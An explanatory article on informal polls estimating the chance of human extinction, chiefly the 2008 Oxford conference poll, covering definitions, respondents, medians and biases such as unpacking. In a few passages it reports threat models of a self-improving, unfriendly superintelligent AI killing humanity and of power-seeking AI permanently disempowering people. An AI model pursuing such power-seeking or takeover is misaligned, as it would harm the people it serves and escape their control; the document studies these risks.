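# Informal polls of catastrophic-risk researchers on the chance of human extinction, 2008 to 2026

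## What the polls measure and the terms needed to read them

In July 2008, people at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford answered a questionnaire about disasters that might happen before 2100. Their median answer for the chance of human extinction was 19%, which remains the best-known figure of its kind. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order of size. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) write in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* that participants gave their "best guess". Each person relied on whatever they had in mind while writing, without a count of past extinctions or a shared model of future ones. The polls that followed, up to 2026, produced the same kind of number.

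### A probability with no frequency behind it

Most familiar probabilities are based on counting. An insurer can put the yearly chance of a house fire at one in a thousand because it has records of many houses. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no cases to count, and nobody would be left to record one. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once".

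The long survival of humans and their ancestors gives partial evidence about the risk from natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites a calculation by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on the survival record of the genus *Homo*, that puts the chance of extinction from hazards unrelated to human activity below 1 in 870,000 per year. Over the 92 years from 2008 to 2100, that is at most about 1 in 9,500, or roughly 0.01%. The calculation does not account for ways in which a modern, tightly connected civilisation might be more fragile than a band of hunters. If 19% is anywhere near right, almost all of the risk has to come from things that people have made or will make, such as engineered viruses or machines more capable than their makers. These have no comparable track record, so researchers must, in ÓhÉigeartaigh's view,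 estimate the risks from what little evidence they have.

The researchers polled rely mostly on judgement. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that put a number on some catastrophic hazard and found that 45%, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. Such an opinion can still be a probability, of the kind statisticians call subjective or Bayesian. It measures how strongly a person believes that something will happen, and the person revises it as evidence comes in. Somebody who gives extinction a 19% chance is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball at random from an urn with 19 red balls and 81 white ones.

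*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) illustrates this with a traveller outside a cave who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. The lion either lives there or doesn't, so the probability of a lion describes what the traveller knows rather than a frequency. The cave is still unsafe in the only sense that helps the traveller decide whether to go in.

Two respondents can give very different numbers without either having made an arithmetic mistake. The right number can also change over time as the evidence changes, so an answer of 10% in 2008 and one of 30% in 2026 need not contradict each other. The outcome will show very little about which answers were right. A person who said 19% thought humanity would probably survive, so finding it alive and well in 2101 would not prove them wrong. A weather forecaster makes thousands of forecasts, so one can check whether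 it rained on about a fifth of the days given a 20% chance of rain, but the extinction question comes up only once.

Bostrom defines the relevant probability as roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have, given the evidence now available. Poll respondents are not ideal observers, so their answers can differ from that probability. People who use subjective probabilities are normally expected to give their reasons, so that others can challenge them and change the estimate, but informal polls usually collect only the numbers. Beard and colleagues report that a few hours of basic training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty, but that few of those who have published estimates of extinction risk mention having done any.

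### Four outcomes that a question can name

A percentage means nothing until one knows what it is a percentage of, and the polls have not all asked about the same thing.

*Global catastrophe* is the loosest term. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that hosted the 2008 conference, described global catastrophic risks on the event's website as those that seriously threaten human well-being on a global scale. More precise thresholds vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another, from the Global Challenges Foundation, of a tenth of the world's population, which today would be about 800 million people. The 1918 influenza killed somewhere between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1 to 5% of everyone alive, so it meets the first threshold but falls well short of the second. Pollsters usually avoid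 this ambiguity by stating a death toll, such as one million or one billion.

*Extinction* means the death of every human being. To cause it, a disaster would have to reach people in every environment that humans inhabit and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. A war that killed 99% of the present population would still leave some 80 million people. A respondent can therefore expect a nuclear war this century and still put the chance that it causes extinction at a fraction of a percent.

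The people who run these polls have a reason to ask about extinction separately from lesser catastrophes. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction prevents all the lives that might have followed, over perhaps a billion years. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war.

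If extinction is so bad because the future is lost, other events might cause the same loss, and the third term, *existential catastrophe*, covers them too. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom separated disasters that humanity could endure from terminal ones, which either annihilate people or permanently cripple their prospects. On the later and more widely used definition, an existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe are extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the level of technology it could have; flawed realisation, in which it reaches that level but in a dismal and irreparable way; and subsequent ruination, in which it reaches that level in good shape but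 later ruins its prospects.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes a totalitarian government that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, after which most people live badly. The takeover need not kill anyone. A respondent who thinks this fairly likely should count it in a poll about existential catastrophe but not in one about extinction. Extinction can also happen without an existential catastrophe. If people chose, over a long time, to change themselves so much that their descendants belonged to another species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but on both Bostrom's and Greaves's definitions this need not be a catastrophe.

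The broader term covers more outcomes but is harder to apply. Greaves points out that nobody living under the world government could be sure it was permanent. Even a witness might therefore not know whether an existential catastrophe had taken place. Someone also has to decide what counts as "desirable". ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the criticism that Bostrom's picture of a good future owes a lot to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits, and that most people alive would probably not share that picture. Two respondents who agree on every fact about the coming century could give different answers because they want different things from it.

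The term *permanent disempowerment* entered the polls along with concern about artificial intelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), define it as humanity's permanent loss of any meaningful influence over the future of civilisation and of any realistic way to regain it. They add that people might survive this and even prosper. It is debatable whether such an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), includes a separate premise that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, and grants that a reader could question it.

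Some polls combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), run by the organisers of a summit that year, asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, "AGI" for artificial general intelligence). One respondent put extinction alone below 10% and gave disempowerment a significant chance, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans of the present-day sort were left. The chance of either outcome is at least as high as the chance of extinction alone, so answers to this question will tend to be higher than answers to the 2008 one, even from people with identical views.

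### The people who answered

Nearly all the respondents come from a small research community, or from its edges. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call the field Existential Risk Studies and date the methodical study of human extinction to the previous two decades. The field's early centre was the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in November 2005 and the university closed in April 2024. The institute's staff included Anders Sandberg, who wrote up the 2008 poll with Bostrom, and the philosopher Toby Ord. Cambridge set up its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, and Beard and colleagues also count the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Future of Life Institute among the field's institutions.

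The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The Oxford institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which later ran the 2026 summit. Ord had founded Giving What We Can, one of the movement's first organisations. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, recommended a grant of up to £13.4 million to the institute in 2018.

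The overlap has an intellectual basis. If the future could hold an enormous number of lives, even a tiny reduction in the chance of losing it is worth a great deal. Bostrom calculates, on what he treats as conservative assumptions, that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. A person who accepts this could join the field while thinking extinction very unlikely. Still, people who think the danger is large are probably more drawn to studying it than people who think it is negligible, and a poll at one of the field's own events misses most of the second group.

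The polls also miss many specialists in particular hazards. In volcanology, for example, Beard and colleagues report that writers on existential risk favour one estimate of how often the largest eruptions occur, though volcanologists often find it pessimistic and most other estimates are lower. But it isn't obvious who counts as an expert on an event that no discipline has observed. The specialists may never have thought about extinction, whereas the people polled have at least spent time on the question.

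### Median, mean and interquartile range

Answers to questions about extinction vary so widely that the choice of summary statistic matters. Suppose seven people give these invented probabilities: 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 80%.

The *median* is the middle answer, the fourth of the seven, which is 10%. The *mean* is the sum of the answers, 151.1, divided by seven, or about 21.6%. The same answers therefore give two headline figures, one more than twice the other, mostly because of the person at 80%. If that person had answered 40%, the mean would be about 15.9% and the median would still be 10%.

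The mean barely reflects differences among very low estimates. If the most optimistic of the seven respondents changed their answer from one in a thousand to one in a million, a thousandfold drop, the mean would fall by about a hundredth of a percentage point and the median wouldn't change. The median is sensitive to who answers, however. If the optimist left the question blank, the median of the six remaining answers would be 15%, the midpoint between 10% and 20%.

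The *interquartile range* is the range that contains the middle half of the answers. Conventions for calculating it differ when there are so few people. A simple one takes the middle of the three answers below the median and the middle of the three above, which gives 1% to 35%. This is the first figure to look for in any of these polls, because "10%" on its own wrongly suggests that these seven people roughly agree.

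Combining medians can also mislead, as Beard and colleagues warn. Suppose three people each estimate the chance that somebody builds a superintelligent machine this century, and the chance that such a machine, once built, kills everyone. The first says 10% and 90%, the second 50% and 50%, and the third 90% and 10%. Both medians are 50%, and multiplying them gives 25%. But multiplying each person's own estimates gives a 9%, 25% and 9% chance of extinction by this route, with a median of 9%.

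### Informal polls and structured elicitation

Most of these polls are informal, meaning that someone gives a questionnaire to the people at an event or on a mailing list and takes the median answer. Pollsters hope that individual errors will cancel, but that requires independent answers, and delegates who have spent three days listening to the same talks may not give them. Structured elicitation adds steps between the question and the final number. In the Delphi technique, developed by the American research organisation RAND in the 1950s, a panel answers in rounds. After each round, a facilitator sends back an anonymous summary with everyone's reasons, those with extreme answers have to defend them, and everyone may revise. The newer IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets participants argue directly and then collects their final estimates in private.

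The steps in a structured method can change what people are willing to say. When David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they at first disputed that it could happen. After he pressed them to explain why it was impossible and had them think through what such a disease would need to be like, they gave usable estimates with a fair degree of consensus. Beard and colleagues, who report this case, rate structured methods as more rigorous than simple polls and better at handling uncertainty, but harder to carry out and no less vulnerable to a biased choice of experts. When they wrote, nobody had used Delphi to put a number on existential risk. The first large forecasting tournament in which specialists and practised forecasters argued over the chance of extinction and revised their answers took place in 2022.

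## The 2008 Oxford conference poll: participants, questions and results

In July 2008, the Future of Humanity Institute gave out a questionnaire at a conference it was running in Oxford, and Sandberg and Bostrom published the medians in a five-page report. The poll used none of the steps of a structured elicitation. To judge the figures, it helps to know who was in the room, which lectures they had already heard, and the exact wording of the questions. The report covers these only briefly, but other records of the conference fill some of the gaps.

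### The conference

The Global Catastrophic Risk Conference ran from the evening of Thursday 17 July to the afternoon of Sunday 20 July, in a lecture theatre at Oxford's Saïd Business School. Bostrom organised it with Milan Ćirković, an astrophysicist at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. One of the speakers, Hughes (2008), in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford*, gives the purpose as bringing together authors from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume of essays that Bostrom and Ćirković had edited and that had come out two weeks earlier. The James Martin Institute, another Oxford centre, was a co-sponsor, according to Reason's *TEOTWAWKI!*, the first of three dispatches that the magazine's science correspondent, Ronald Bailey, sent from the conference. (The Future of Humanity Institute paid for Bailey's travel and set no conditions on the reporting.)

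In Brooks's *The end of the world is not nigh* (2008), a report for *New Scientist*, Bostrom explains that gathering academic researchers makes it possible to see which risks are most serious. The questionnaire covered eight hazards, which suited his aim of comparing them.

The conference programme (Future of Humanity Institute, 2008) listed 21 lectures by 24 people. Sir Crispin Tickell, who directed a policy programme at Oxford, opened the conference on Thursday with a keynote about human pressure on the environment. Friday's lectures were on general questions. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, spoke about why societies neglect rare disasters. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the particle laboratory CERN, discussed whether new high-energy experiments could do harm. Other speakers that day covered insurance, the recovery of ecosystems, social collapse, and the biases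 of people who expect the world to end.

Saturday began with three lectures on asteroids, comets and exploding stars, and one on the far future of the universe. The virologist John Oxford then spoke about the 1918 influenza, and Ali Nouri of Princeton spoke about biotechnology. Joseph Cirincione of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works against nuclear proliferation, spoke about nuclear war, and William Potter and Gary Ackerman spoke about nuclear terrorism. Sunday morning included one lecture on artificial intelligence and one on nanotechnology. Other lectures on Sunday covered the sociology of doomsday beliefs, how to estimate very small probabilities, and climate change.

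### Who could have answered, and what they had heard

Sandberg and Bostrom describe the respondents only as participants in the conference, which was not limited to invited experts. The registration page for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008) offered places for a fee, with a reduced rate of £40 for students with proof of status. Bailey, in Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, calls the audience on the opening evening "small, and rather dapper".

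The closest thing to an attendance list is from a workshop on government policy the next day, which many of the same people attended. Tickell's *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) lists 28 people, 17 of whom had lectured at the conference or had opened or closed it. The other 11 include two British civil servants, a director at an investment firm and an Oxford economist, some of whom may have come only for the workshop.

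If the respondents were like the lecturers, few of them worked on artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was the only one of the 24 lecturers whose organisation was devoted to it. The poll's figure for AI would then come mostly from experts on other subjects, such as comets, viruses or arms treaties. But staff and friends of the Future of Humanity Institute, who already took AI risk seriously, may have filled in more than their share of the forms. Bostrom had singled out advanced nanotechnology and superintelligent machines as new sources of risk two weeks before the conference, in Patterson's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts* (2008). The published record does not show which group supplied most of the responses.

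It is also unclear when people answered. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* website gives the time of the survey only as "during the conference". Participants could have handed in the form on Friday, before the lectures on nanotechnology and AI, or on Sunday afternoon, shortly after them.

The lectures on artificial intelligence and nanotechnology were the alarming ones. According to Bailey's article in Reason, *The End of Humanity*, Yudkowsky argued that a machine with access to its own source code could improve itself very rapidly, and that if it were unfriendly there would be no final battle and nowhere to hide. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, described desktop factories that would use trillions of tiny machines to build nearly any product from simple raw materials. They said these products would include weapons far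 more powerful than today's, and that whoever had them would have a strong incentive to strike first. The speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, Bailey reported, accepted that neither could cause extinction.

Respondents put the hazards in much the same order, with AI and nanotechnology weapons the most likely to cause extinction and nuclear terrorism the least likely. The lectures may have persuaded them, but it is just as possible that they already shared the opinions of the speakers, many of whom had written for the same book.

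In Brooks's report, most of the other speakers were reassuring. Nouri thought that dangerous pathogens had become harder to produce unnoticed because the biotechnology industry had fewer, more automated suppliers. David Morrison, NASA's leading expert on asteroid threats, said that no asteroid like the one that ended the Cretaceous was on its way. Mangano dismissed the idea that the Large Hadron Collider, due to start later that year, would make dangerous particles or black holes. Oxford considered the H5N1 influenza virus a real threat but thought governments were well prepared for it. Brooks may have made the talks sound a little more reassuring than they were. He reported that Cirincione put the threat of nuclear war at its lowest for 15 years, but in his abstract in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), Cirincione made the narrower claim that the prospects for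 a solution were the best in almost 15 years.

Still, an audience that simply added up the risks described in these lectures would probably not have reached a median of 19% for extinction. The highest figures in the poll were for AI and nanotechnology weapons, and Brooks lists both technologies among the threats that nobody could yet quantify.

Some respondents may also have had other people's estimates in mind. Bailey's dispatch on the opening evening mentions the astronomer Martin Rees's forecast that civilisation had a 50% chance of surviving to 2100, and Rees had written the foreword to the book on sale at the conference. People who have just seen a number tend to give answers closer to it, which psychologists call anchoring. However, it is unclear whether anyone quoted Rees from the stage, and his forecast was about civilisation rather than the human species.

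### What the form asked

Sandberg and Bostrom report that participants gave their best guess at the chance of "disasters of different types before 2100". For each of eight hazards, participants estimated the probability of at least one million dead, at least one billion dead, and human extinction. One further question covered extinction from all causes, so a complete form held 25 numbers.

A disaster that kills a billion people has also killed a million, so a consistent person's probabilities can only fall or stay level as the three thresholds rise. One billion was about 15% of the world's population in 2008. One million was less than 0.02%, which is low for anything described as a global catastrophe. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) page had excluded a disaster with 10,000 deaths and included one with 10 million, but set no threshold between them. The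 poll's first threshold, one million deaths, falls within that range.

The rows count deaths in two ways. For wars, nuclear wars, nuclear terrorism and superintelligent AI, respondents estimated the chance based on the *total* killed over the 92 years. For natural pandemics, engineered pandemics and nanotechnology accidents, only the *single biggest* event counts. Ten wars that each killed 200,000 people would therefore pass the one-million mark, but ten pandemics of the same size would not. This makes the first column a poor guide to whether respondents thought war or disease more dangerous. The difference matters much less for extinction, which would normally take one overwhelming event.

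The categories also overlap. Deaths in a nuclear war belong in the rows for both war and nuclear war, and deaths from a nanotechnology weapon that one state used against another would belong in the rows for both war and nanotechnology weapons. Nanotechnology weapons and accidents have separate rows, while a single row covers engineered pandemics, whether the release is deliberate or accidental.

The AI question also concerns the overall chance of deaths by 2100, so answers should allow for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligent machine by then. Someone who thinks such a machine has a 10% chance of existing this century, and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does, should answer 5%. So should someone who is sure it will be built but gives it a 5% chance of killing everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom report no question about how likely the machine is to be built, so readers can't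 tell how far the figure reflects doubt that it will exist and how far it reflects confidence that it would be safe.

Sources disagree about whether the 2100 deadline applies to the estimates for single hazards. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of published estimates of existential risk, notes that Beard and colleagues recorded these estimates as having no time frame, and thinks, without being certain, that this was a mistake. Aird is very probably right, because the report's opening sentence applies the date to disasters of every type, as does the short description of the survey on the Future of Humanity Institute's website. The confusion is understandable, though, because only the bottom row of the table repeats the words "prior to 2100".

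### The medians

The full results, in the order in which Sandberg and Bostrom give them, are these:

| Hazard, before 2100 | 1 million or more deaths | 1 billion or more deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons (number killed) | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI (total killed) | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Wars of every kind, civil wars included (total killed) | 98% | 30% | 4% |
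| Engineered pandemics (single biggest only) | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars (total killed) | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotech accidents (single biggest only) | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemics (single biggest only) | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism (total killed) | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes together | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The overall figure has its own entry in the appendix of individual answers, so it seems to be the median reply to a separate question rather than the sum of the rows above it.

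The ranking of the risks depends heavily on the severity of the outcome. For a million deaths, war ranks first at 98%, followed by natural pandemics at 60%, while AI is second from last at 10%. For extinction, AI ties for first with nanotechnology weapons, and natural pandemics fall to second from last.

The AI row is the only one in the table with the same median, 5%, for a billion dead and for extinction. Equal medians don't prove that each person gave the same number twice, but they suggest that the typical respondent thought a superintelligent machine was unlikely to kill a billion people and leave the rest alive. Yudkowsky described the danger the same way on Sunday. An earthquake or an influenza virus has no aim, whereas a machine that aimed to get rid of people would presumably go on to kill the survivors.

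Respondents gave natural pandemics a 60% chance of killing a million people, a 5% chance of killing a billion and a 0.05% chance of causing human extinction. The extinction figure is still about five times the upper limit that the survival record of the genus *Homo* suggests for all natural hazards combined over the same period.

Respondents thought an engineered pandemic was half as likely as a natural one to kill a million people but twice as likely to kill a billion, and they put its chance of causing extinction at 2%. This makes sense if someone can design a pathogen worse than any that has evolved. Nouri's lecture covered such work, including experiments that recreated the 1918 flu virus from scratch and others that modified viruses to evade natural immunity.

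Nuclear war has the same medians as engineered pandemics for a million and a billion dead, and half the median for extinction. A nuclear war would have to kill most of its victims indirectly to reach a billion deaths. According to Bailey's notes on Cirincione's lecture, an exchange of most of the American and Russian arsenals would immediately kill between about 130 and 290 million people in the two countries. Smoke and dust would then block sunlight and cool the planet. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, a blog post written four days after the conference, Sandberg (2008) identifies famine from failed harvests as the main cause of death and says that new simulations of this "nuclear winter" had renewed concern about nuclear war.

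Respondents gave all wars together a 4% chance of causing extinction, and nuclear war 1%. They must have had other weapons in mind for the difference, and the obvious candidates in the table are engineered viruses and nanotechnology. Yet they gave nanotechnology weapons alone 5%, more than all wars together. These answers could be consistent if respondents thought terrorists or a lone individual might use the weapons outside any war, a danger that Phoenix and Treder raised. Respondents may also have filled in the rows one at a time without checking them against each other.

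The median estimate for a nanotechnology accident was a tenth of the median for nanotechnology weapons. Respondents who worried about nanotechnology were mainly concerned about its deliberate use.

### Hazards and advice that respondents added

The form's list of eight hazards left out much of what the conference had covered. Three lectures dealt with threats from space and one with climate change, but the list included neither topic. It also omitted totalitarianism and social collapse, which had chapters in the new book. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that they did not mean the list to include all the biggest risks, and they invited respondents to write in their own.

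Several people added a totalitarian world government, climate disasters, ecological or resource crises, or "other risks", some specified and some unknowable. The form measured every risk in deaths, which suits totalitarianism badly because it need not kill anyone. That may be why the form had no row for it, although Bostrom had mentioned despotism to Patterson as one of the leading dangers of the near to medium term.

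Respondents also wrote in more specific risks, including asteroid and comet impacts, bad crisis management, high-tech attacks on societies that depend on fragile computer systems, microbes brought back to Earth by space probes, electromagnetic pulses, genocide, and a decline in quality assurance. Someone also listed physics research, although Sandberg wrote in a blog post that "nobody took physics disasters seriously" at the conference. His remark was probably a fair account of the discussion, but it evidently didn't apply to every response on the forms.

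Sandberg also ranked unknown threats high. The blog post lists the top concerns at the conference as bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", meaning extinction events that nobody has yet thought of. The argument for this last concern is that if disasters explain the apparent absence of alien civilisations, they must be very large and hard to predict even for a civilisation that suspects they exist. The poll's eight hazards did not include unknown threats, but respondents who found this argument convincing could count such threats towards the overall risk of extinction.

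The form also asked what respondents would recommend to policymakers. On nuclear weapons, several wanted disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to cause an existential catastrophe. They also proposed making accidental launches less likely and reducing stocks of highly enriched uranium, which a terrorist group would need for a crude bomb. On biotechnology, suggestions included worldwide regulation, defences against misuse, and a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to study catastrophic risks and act on them.

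Respondents disagreed about whether to fund nanotechnology, AI and technologies for enhancing human thought. Some would have avoided funding them. Others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would develop the technologies first, understand the dangers and perhaps use the results against other hazards. The poll's two highest extinction medians were for risks from nanotechnology and AI.

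Other proposals applied to disasters in general, such as preparing for whole categories of disaster instead of single types, making societies more resilient, and building refuges. The economist Robin Hanson had discussed refuges in his lecture on social collapse. He argued that if people differ a lot in how well they withstand a disaster, it may be worth increasing the difference by creating sanctuaries from which a few survivors could rebuild.

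The day after the conference, the policy workshop drew up recommendations for the British government, some of which closely resemble the respondents' advice on uranium and biotechnology. Tickell records another recommendation, that governments assessing catastrophic risks should use techniques such as prediction markets, the Delphi method and peer review, and watch for institutional agendas and cognitive biases that might skew the results. The conference poll, which many of the workshop participants had had the chance to fill in, used none of these techniques.

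### What the report leaves out

Sandberg and Bostrom do not give the number of people who answered. This is the most serious omission, because two or three extra forms can shift a median noticeably in a group of 20 but barely in a group of 200. They also do not give the number who received a form, so readers cannot calculate a response rate or tell whether the people who answered were more worried than those who didn't. Some people skipped questions, and the medians leave out the blanks.

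The respondents' fields are missing too, so readers cannot compare the biologists' estimates for pandemics with the physicists', or check whether experts on a hazard rated its risk higher or lower than others did. It is also unclear whether the lecturers or the organisers took part.

The report does not include the questionnaire, so it is unclear whether respondents were given definitions of "superintelligent AI" and "molecular nanotech". It is also unclear whether they estimated the overall risk before or after the eight hazards, and the order could have affected that estimate. They could probably write in any number, since few preset scales would produce a median of 0.03%. The median of 19% would be an unusual best guess for one person to give, and may be the midpoint between two middle answers, such as 18% and 20%.

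The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* page lists the survey among technical reports that were too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interest for a journal. Its authors advise taking the results with a grain of salt.

The report shows the spread of opinion only in the plots in its appendix, so the printed figures don't show whether the people behind the 19% roughly agreed. Each answer is a grey dot, which the authors moved slightly so that dots with the same value would not hide one another, and a bar marks the median. The report gives no mean, range or interquartile range. A reader who wants the number of respondents has to count the dots, which gives only the number who answered that particular question.

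## What the 2008 figures can support: the authors' caveats and the arithmetic

Sandberg and Bostrom give two reasons for taking the results with a grain of salt. Some of the blank answers they left out may have meant zero, and they expect biases in the answers, including unpacking bias, the availability heuristic, and "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism". They don't estimate how large these effects are or which way each would move the medians, but earlier psychology experiments help with the direction. Separately, because the figures are medians, adding up rows of the table or dividing one figure by another may give a number that doesn't match any respondent's answers.

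### The grain of salt

People overrate the precision of their own judgement, which is a good reason for general caution. In an experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), volunteers picked the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. At odds of up to 3 to 1, they were about as accurate as they thought. At 1,000 to 1, about one answer in a thousand should have been wrong, but 19% were. At a million to one or more, 10% were still wrong. A second group, who first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, did only somewhat better.

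Experts have the same trouble once they go beyond their data. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, and none of the ranges contained it.

The poll's median of 0.05% for extinction by a natural pandemic is odds of about 2,000 to 1 against, and the 0.03% for nuclear terrorism is about 3,300 to 1. Answering quiz questions with two possible answers is very different from estimating the chance of human extinction, so the experiment doesn't show that the true chances are much higher. But people who are wrong so often when they give odds of 1,000 to 1 probably can't tell 2,000 to 1 from 3,300 to 1, so the order of the bottom two hazards means very little. Overconfidence would make the tiny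 figures too small and any very high ones too large, but it has no obvious direction for a middling figure like 19%.

### Blanks that may have meant zero

Someone who thinks nuclear terrorism could not kill everyone might skip the question instead of writing "0". Leaving such blanks out of the calculation makes the median too high.

The effect can be large. Suppose that nine people answer a question with 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and that six others leave it blank. The median of the nine answers is 5%. If all six blanks meant zero, the median is the eighth of fifteen answers. The zeros take the first six places and 0.1% the seventh, so the median is 0.5%, a tenth of the figure the organisers would have printed. Every two blanks that meant zero move the median down one place among the written answers. If such blanks outnumber the written answers, the median is zero.

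This correction can only lower a median, but applying it to the 2008 figures requires knowing how many people left each question blank. It is most plausible for hazards that some respondents would have found far-fetched, such as nanotechnology, and least plausible for the overall risk, since few people who attend a conference on global catastrophes can think extinction before 2100 impossible. A person who skipped that question more likely ran out of time or thought no number was defensible.

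Blanks of this second kind are harmless only if the people who left them would have answered much like everyone else. Different rows may also come from different sets of people because of these blanks, which is another reason to be careful when comparing the rows with the total.

### Unpacking bias

People tend to give an event a higher probability when it is split into named parts. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the classic demonstration in 1978, using the example of cars that won't start. As Slovic and colleagues describe it, students looked at a fault tree, a diagram that branches into the possible causes of a failure, and estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each cause. One group of 93 saw six named causes plus "all other problems", and put 7.8% of failures under "other". A second group of 29 saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition or mischief.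 The first group had put 39% of failures under those three causes, so the second group should have put 46.8% under "other". Instead, they put 14% there and attributed most of the missing failures to the battery, the fuel system and the engine.

A follow-up study is closer to what happened at Oxford, because its participants also estimated the total. Those who saw a shortened tree judged starting failure from all causes to be less likely than did those who saw the full tree.

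Expertise doesn't remove the effect. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience put 21.5% under "other" when they saw the shortened tree, while the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports experiments in which people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error of this kind but still didn't adjust fully for the missing causes.

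Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here P(A, B) is the judged probability that A is true rather than B, when exactly one of them is true. The support, s, is the strength of the evidence the person has in mind for each. The theory's main assumption is that a general description has no more support than a list of the parts it covers, and that the list has no more support than the total support for the parts when judged separately.

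An invented example shows what this could do to a poll. Suppose a respondent gives "extinction before 2100" a support of 1 and "survival" a support of 9, so the judged probability of extinction is 1/10, or 10%. A questionnaire then names pandemics, war, intelligent machines and "anything else". If the respondent gives these supports of 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, which sum to 1.6, the judged probability of extinction can rise as high as 1.6/10.6, or about 15%, even though the respondent has learned nothing new about the world. Naming ways humanity might survive would lower the figure again by adding to the support for survival. As far as the published results show, the conference form named no such ways, though it listed eight ways for people to die.

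The same thing can happen to single hazards. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv the case of a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged the chance of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for death in hospital, 26% for death within a year of leaving it, 55% for survival for between one and ten years, and 69% for longer survival. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the figures should add up to 100%, but their total is 164%. Each physician had compared one specific outcome with a vague "anything else" and had given the specific one too much weight. When half of a group of medical students judged the chance of death in hospital and the other half judged the chance of surviving the stay, their averages added up to 99%.

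Both findings suggest that the form pushed the Oxford figures up. Respondents who rated AI or engineered viruses in isolation would have given each too high a probability, and if the overall question came after the eight hazards, the list would have raised that answer too. But the form also left out some hazards, such as climate change. Respondents who behaved like the students with the shortened tree would have given these too little weight in their total, so a longer list might have produced a figure above 19%.

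A rise of this kind may also not be an error. Redelmeier and colleagues think part of the effect comes from memory, since a list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, and they advise doctors to break broad categories down for that reason. An astronomer who had never thought about engineered viruses might well give a better estimate after reading the form. The Tel Aviv physicians were plainly wrong as a group because their four outcomes covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. A total of 19% can't be checked this way, because it could be too high or too low without breaking any rule of probability.

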